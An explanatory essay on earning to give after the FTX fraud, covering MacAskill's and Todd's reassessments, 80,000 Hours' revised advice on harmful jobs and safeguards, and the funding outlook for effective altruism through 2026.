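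The claim about his career is at least partly true. Bankman-Fried was undecided between earning to give, politics and journalism when he met MacAskill for lunch, and six months later he had an internship at a trading firm. However, he already knew about earning to give and held the moral views that make it attractive, and trading firms recruit many mathematically gifted students who have never heard of effective altruism. By MacAskill's own replaceability test, his influence depends on what Bankman-Fried would have done without the lunch, which nobody knows. MacAskill also did not advise anyone in the Quartz article to found a cryptocurrency exchange.

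It is much harder to settle whether the ideas caused the fraud. Some critics suspect that Bankman-Fried calculated that stealing would do more good than harm. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he had worried about this too, and had half expected the trial to produce a spreadsheet titled something like "cost-benefit analysis of fraud". He now thinks there was no carefully calculated plan, a view he bases largely on *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes argues that executives who commit fraud are rarely just bad people, and rarely weigh the costs and benefits. More often they drift into it almost without thinking. They do something borderline, get praised for the results, and never meet a reaction that would stop them. Because the victims are far away and the harm comes later, it feels like numbers on a screen and doesn't provoke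 the revulsion most people would feel at punching someone in the face.

MacAskill's other argument is that the fraud was so harmful that no utilitarian calculation could have favoured it. This is weaker than it sounds, because a gamble that ends in disaster can look attractive beforehand to someone overconfident, and by MacAskill's own account success had made Bankman-Fried arrogant and unwilling to listen to other people's opinions. Greenberg also reminded MacAskill of an interview in which Bankman-Fried had more or less said he would stake the whole world on a bet with a slightly positive expected value.

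The trial produced no spreadsheet, but some of the testimony fits badly with a purely mindless drift. Ellison, who had run Alameda, told the jury that Bankman-Fried thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his version of utilitarianism, in which only producing the most good mattered. She also said that she had prepared several misleading versions of Alameda's balance sheet for its lenders. She had pleaded guilty and had reason to help the prosecution. Even so, someone can slide into misusing deposits without much thought and then lie about it deliberately, and a person who has already argued himself out of the rule against lying has less to hold him back. MacAskill pointed out that utilitarian philosophers have defended strong moral rules for centuries because people who calculate case by case go wrong. That is a good defence of utilitarianism, but Ellison testified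 that Bankman-Fried had heard such defences and rejected them.

MacAskill did allow for indirect influence. One possibility is moral licensing, a proposed effect in which doing something good makes people feel entitled to do something bad, although he was unsure how well the experiments replicate. Someone who plans to give away billions might feel entitled to do a lot wrong. MacAskill also worried about a general inattention to what could go wrong. This seems more plausible, because someone who wants money for himself has less and less use for each extra million, and so some reason to stop gambling once he is rich. Someone who wants money for the world's problems can always use more, and 80,000 Hours had told its podcast listeners that this made very risky bets rational. But the charity was praising a trait Bankman-Fried already had, since his colleagues at Alameda were complaining about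 his recklessness four years before that podcast.

Greenberg favours an explanation that has little to do with philosophy. After interviewing people who knew Bankman-Fried, he thinks it reasonably likely that Bankman-Fried feels little or no empathy or guilt, two of the things that keep other people from doing harm. MacAskill would only say "maybe", since depression, autism or medication could also explain why someone seems emotionally flat. If Greenberg is right, the movement erred more in trusting Bankman-Fried so much than in what it taught him.

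The critics have the best case on that point, and MacAskill conceded much of it in his first public response. Cryptocurrency had a poor reputation, and a founder who planned to give everything away seemed different from the rest. Sequoia, one of FTX's main investors, published a long, admiring profile in 2022 that described the lunch with MacAskill. That spring, when Bankman-Fried was interested in investing in Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk. In turn, MacAskill and the former Alameda staff were reassured that firms like Sequoia had examined the company. Each group assumed that the other had looked closely at the part it couldn't judge for itself. It is harder to say how many customers deposited money because of this, since most presumably wanted to trade cryptocurrency and would have used some exchange anyway.

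MacAskill could lend Bankman-Fried credibility without knowing about his crimes, and there is no good evidence that he knew. He has said that he saw no clear signs of them, and that Michael Lewis, the financial writer who was following Bankman-Fried for a book, reported seeing none either. The thing he found oddest was FTX's attempt to raise money in the Middle East, which Lewis told him about in the Bahamas in September 2022. MacAskill asked Singh, the head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh said no.

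## What the advice says now about harm and ambition

In May 2023, six months after FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours listed the changes it had made to its advice. It stood by the great majority of what it had published, but it now used Bankman-Fried, once its positive example of earning to give, as a negative one, and discussed harm and corruption at greater length. The charity had also grown more sceptical of ambitious earning to give, which means trying to become extremely rich in order to donate, though it thought this could still do good "with the right safeguards".

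Other changes applied to all careers. The staff now advise readers to generally limit the downsides, for themselves and for the world, before pursuing the upside. They also put more weight on character, began to vet the people they feature more thoroughly, and toned down their talk of doing "the most good". They thought Bankman-Fried's naive maximising had plausibly contributed to the decisions behind the collapse. Naive maximising means pursuing one measured good as far as possible while ignoring ordinary moral rules and the chance of being wrong.

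The rule about downsides is probably the most useful of these. It still allows the gamble from the charity's 2022 podcast, but it forbids a donor from making the same bet with her customers' deposits. Better vetting might have achieved less, since by 2021 even some colleagues who had walked out of Alameda thought they had misjudged Bankman-Fried.

### What Todd changed his mind about

Benjamin Todd published his conclusions on the EA Forum in a personal capacity. He decided to stop treating effective altruists as more trustworthy than other people. He still thought the typical effective altruist probably was more trustworthy, but he wanted the movement to act as if more than 1% of the people it attracts are dangerous, meaning able to do ambitious things but reckless, deceptive or self-deluded. He had also taken financial success as a sign of competence. His new rule of thumb was to look harder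 at anyone on his own side who seems to be doing unusually well, roughly the opposite of what people did as FTX grew.

Todd was less inclined to blame the movement's ideas, which he thought mattered less than personality and ordinary human weakness. Like MacAskill, he considered the fraud a bad bet even by Bankman-Fried's own standards. Bankman-Fried's bad judgment puzzled him more than the appetite for risk, but he conceded that extreme views about risk may have helped Bankman-Fried rationalise the fraud.

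Todd saw little in these events that counted against software engineers donating part of their salaries. He had become more sceptical of encouraging people to aim for billions, because the idea is more likely to attract dangerous maximisers, gives one person a great deal of influence, and "now has a bad track record". That record consists mostly of one man's case, and nobody has counted the people who tried to get rich for charity and failed without hurting anyone, so we don't know how often the strategy ends in disaster. But even rare disasters would be a serious concern, because FTX's failure alone locked more than a million people out of their money.

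### The current page beside the 2013 article

In *Earning to give*, its main page on the subject, 80,000 Hours says that donors must believe their job is morally neutral or positive, a condition MacAskill left out of the Quartz article. That still leaves the judgement to the person who profits from the job, and Bankman-Fried could easily have believed it about running a cryptocurrency exchange. The charity also says that people who earn to give typically donate 20–50% of their salary. MacAskill's banker gave half. Wildeford had counted people who gave only a tenth, but the charity now points such donors to a separate 10% pledge.

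The arithmetic has hardly changed, but the example now uses a Google engineer instead of the banker and a chief executive instead of the ordinary nonprofit worker.

| | Quartz article, 2013 (whole career) | Current page (one year) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in the higher-earning job | $10 million | $250,000 |
| Donations | $5 million | $125,000 |
| Left for the donor, before tax | $5 million | $125,000 |
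| Pay in the nonprofit job | $2.5 million | $65,000 |
| Nonprofit salaries funded | 2 | 1.9 |

80,000 Hours says the engineer could pay "several" chief executives, but the figure is just under two. The nonprofit salary comes from a 2012 survey, in which nearly half of large organisations paid their chief executives more than $150,000. The engineer's donation wouldn't cover the chief executive's salary at any of those organisations.

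The charity says nobody can conclude from the table that the engineer did more good than he would have done at a nonprofit, because there may have been no good chief executives in his areas of interest who lacked funding. Sinick made a similar objection to the original article. As a more precise test, the charity suggests asking an organisation whether it would rather have your work or, say, $30,000 a year from you. The organisation knows who else has applied and how much money it has, so its answer accounts for both replaceability and the shortage of talent, which MacAskill had to guess at. However, it may be too polite to tell an applicant that it would prefer the money.

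The engineer is Jeff Kaufman. He and his wife, Julia Wise, donated about $2 million over 13 years, roughly half of it to charities that GiveWell recommends. He estimates that this half saved about 200 people, at $5,000 a life. In mid-2022, a few months before FTX failed, he left Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is developing a way to detect new pandemics early by monitoring wastewater. The couple now donate much less and expect to do most of their good through their jobs. Of the two people the charity discusses most on the page, one went to prison and the other moved to direct work. Kaufman's move isn't evidence against his earlier choice, because he had always been able to switch, and 80,000 Hours recommends high-earning jobs partly because they build skills that people can use elsewhere.

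MacAskill wrote in 2013 that it was "in fact better" to earn a lot and donate it. His charity now says that earning to give isn't typically the best way to make a difference, but is worth considering for many people. It also treats earning to give as a measurable baseline, so that people can work out how much good they could do by donating and then look for something better. Kaufman had read MacAskill's argument that way from the start.

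### The rule against harmful jobs

MacAskill's academic paper had defended taking a morally controversial job if it paid sufficiently more than an innocuous one. He also co-wrote 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its default advice is not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good. This would probably rule out weapons development, one of the controversial careers MacAskill had discussed in 2013. The article predates FTX's collapse (it uses employment figures from 2017), and the charity expanded its case against harmful careers afterwards.

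Some of the reasons against taking a harmful job are moral. The job may violate people's rights, and even someone who believes that only consequences matter should allow for being wrong, since fewer than a quarter of the 931 philosophers in one survey leaned toward that view. There are also practical reasons. A harmful job often damages your character, your reputation and the reputation of any movement you belong to. You have probably overestimated its benefits, especially if it brings you money or status. And a similar but harmless job often pays almost as well, such as one in venture capital instead of a branch of finance that sells misleading products.

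The charity does allow exceptions. On its rough reading of the philosophical literature, many people would accept a serious harm if the benefits were 100 times larger, though the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to more than 1,000 times depending on their moral views. If the harm is only a side effect, or the people affected have consented, benefits two to five times larger may be enough.

80,000 Hours tests the rule on a financier who earns $200,000 and donates $50,000. It estimates that a dollar given as cash through GiveDirectly is worth at least 20 times as much as a dollar given to a random American, and a dollar to the Against Malaria Foundation about 80 times as much. At the higher rate, the financier's donations are worth $4 million a year, or about seven lives. By one rough estimate, a typical finance worker does about $70,000 of harm to the American economy each year, so the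 benefits are more than 50 times the harm. 80,000 Hours also argues that the average harm can't be nearly as large as the benefit, because the roughly six million people working in American finance would then be causing tens of millions of deaths a year.

The ratio depends heavily on where the money goes, and would be about 14 if the financier gave to GiveDirectly. Even a ratio of 50 falls short of 100, so the careers charity also considers what kind of harm the job involves. It accepts working for a hedge fund that profits from other willing traders, but not selling people mortgages while hiding the risk that they won't be able to pay. It also concedes that an average is a poor guide to the worst jobs, which was Brooke Allen's complaint about mortgage securitisation.

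An exchange like FTX might well have passed such a test, since customers chose to trade there. The charity covers Bankman-Fried's conduct in a separate list of forbidden actions, which includes committing fraud or stealing while earning to give. That prohibition is plainly right, but it only helps readers who are willing to follow a rule when their own calculation favors breaking it, and Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried was not willing to do so.

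### Two kinds of corruption

One danger for well-paid donors, even in harmless jobs, is that their altruism can fade. On its earning-to-give page, 80,000 Hours warns that if all your friends are talking about the latest Ferrari, it will be hard to keep donating. The charity was very worried about this when it started, but says it has since seen many people stick to their plans. It gives no dropout rate, and people who quietly stop donating are less likely to stay in touch with it, so the danger may be greater than it appears to the charity.

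The charity worries more about the temptation to act unethically to protect a fortune and the influence that comes with it. It doesn't think this is a big problem for accountants, doctors or engineers who donate from a salary. The temptation grows with the size of the fortune, and politicians and the heads of large organisations face it too. The charity is therefore unsure how far to recommend ambitious earning to give. Some paths might let a person donate hundreds of times more than others, and it doubts that the world would be better off if every altruist avoided power.

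The advice now recommends safeguards, but most of them would have done little at FTX. A public pledge and friends who also donate make it harder to keep the money, but Bankman-Fried was already promising to give away nearly everything, and he had altruistic people around him. Todd concluded that having people you trust around someone dangerous won't stop that person, particularly if they are strong-willed.

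Bankman-Fried's colleagues confronted him in 2018, and they were the ones who left, so advisers willing to challenge a founder may be less of a safeguard than they sound. MacAskill advised the foundation and had no role in the company's accounts. Delegating the giving wouldn't have helped either. The Future Fund already put unusual emphasis on letting other people make grants on its behalf, which can prevent a rich donor from spending money badly but doesn't affect where the money comes from.

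The remaining safeguard is corporate governance. Directors who could inspect the accounts and dismiss the founder, or an outside firm holding the deposits, might have stopped the transfers to Alameda. But the founder has to agree to these checks, and the founders who most need them are the least likely to agree. Todd raised the possibility that effective altruist organisations should refuse donations from companies that lack proper governance, which would at least give the decision to someone other than the founder. In a forum discussion soon after the collapse, one participant thought that demanding an audit would very likely prevent another FTX but also drive away every other very rich donor.

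### The case for ordinary donors

Some people saw the collapse as a reason to encourage earning to give. Within days, the head of One for the World, a group that recruits donors at companies and business schools, argued on the EA Forum that the movement should recommit to it. He wrote that about 85% of the movement's expected funding had come from two sources, both dependent on a few volatile assets. Yet people who earned to give had told him at a London conference in 2021 that they felt completely undervalued. He wanted many more small and medium-sized donors, as well as more very rich ones.

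Money had also become scarcer. Todd estimated that the capital available to the movement had fallen to about a third of its earlier level, and that an additional dollar from a donor such as a software engineer did roughly twice as much good as it had that summer, before the fraud came to light. Open Philanthropy, which had become the dominant funder again, thought that about 45% of its recent grants aimed at the long-term future wouldn't meet its new standard.

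Ordinary donors can't easily replace a billionaire, however. Todd estimated that it would take about 5,000 Google engineers, each giving 30% of their income, to match one, which is more people than the whole movement had. Another reader of the One for the World post doubted that doubling the value of a donation would change many careers, and guessed that earning to give made sense from about $500,000 a year, not $100,000. But most organisations don't need to replace a billionaire. A charity with a budget of $500,000 would be much safer with ten donors giving $50,000 each than with one foundation grant that might not be renewed.

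The EA Forum's page on *Effective giving* includes a post by a donor who accepted the argument for having a few dozen mid-sized donors but found it hard to put into practice. Each donor has to find and judge organisations in the evenings, after a full-time job, while a foundation has staff to do it.

A later forum post proposed helping people to earn more. Its author thought the movement had drawn the wrong lesson from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, who both became rich young. The author pointed out that the median founder of a billion-dollar company starts it at 34, and suggested that graduates might do better to work at a growing company first. One commenter drew the opposite lesson from FTX, that the movement should stop chasing money and look for people willing to work for very little. Someone already working for very little replied that many good colleagues had left for consulting because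 nobody paid them properly.

### The advice in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, which it thought companies might plausibly build by 2030. It kept its older articles online but promoted them less, and planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. A donor can fund AI safety as easily as malaria nets, so the change didn't exclude earning to give. But the new focus fits badly with a career in which most of the money arrives late, because donations that a graduate expects to make mainly in her forties will be of little use if the critical years are the next five.

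80,000 Hours has visibly neglected earning to give. According to its archive, it last made a major update to its page on the subject in March 2023 and has published only a handful of new items on it since. The page still describes Bankman-Fried as "now charged with fraud", three years after his conviction.

Todd's book, *80,000 Hours* (2026), is more up to date. Penguin published this new edition of the charity's career guide in hardback in May. The online version of one chapter, 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?*, lists earning to give first among five ways to make a bigger contribution, followed by communicating ideas, research, government and building organisations. But the charity sees it "mostly as a baseline" and expects most of its readers to do better in one of the other four.

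The leading example is now Fred Mulder, a dealer in Picasso prints who has given away roughly £10 million over about 50 years, some of it to 80,000 Hours. Mulder considered social work but realised he would be terrible at it, whereas MacAskill's banker chose finance because it paid more. Mulder's story is mainly about personal fit, and that argument holds even if the salary figures are wrong. Todd made the same point on the economics podcast EconTalk (2026), where he recommended earning to give to people who want a corporate career anyway, provided that the work isn't harmful. On harm, the chapter returns to Oskar Schindler, whom MacAskill had once used to defend controversial careers. It now tells readers that they are "probably not Oskar Schindler" and should turn such jobs down.

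By mid-2026 the shortage of money seemed to be ending. In *Predictable Updating About Funding In EA*, Anschell (2026) expected far more funding for the movement's causes. He would have been more surprised if it less than doubled between 2025 and 2028 than if it grew more than eightfold. He concluded that recruiting small donors would become less valuable and direct work more valuable, and he was becoming choosier about his own money-making sidelines, which included sports betting. In the comments, readers connected the forecast to Anthropic, an AI company many of whose staff sympathise with effective altruism. One reader put the wealth of its founders and employees at tens of billions of dollars, which now looks low. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that the 80% of their shares the founders have promised to give away was worth $112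 billion at the price of the November stock market listing, although many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

In 2015, Good Ventures' billions had weakened the case for earning to give in much the same way. There are more donors this time, but most of their wealth is in one company's shares, so a crash would hit all of them at once. They may also underfund some causes. One of Anschell's readers doubted that much of the money would reach animal welfare, and Anschell agreed that the cause would probably gain less than AI safety. Another forum commenter thought the listing probably wouldn't help campaigners who want to pause AI development. An accountant who cares about either cause still has a good reason to earn to give.
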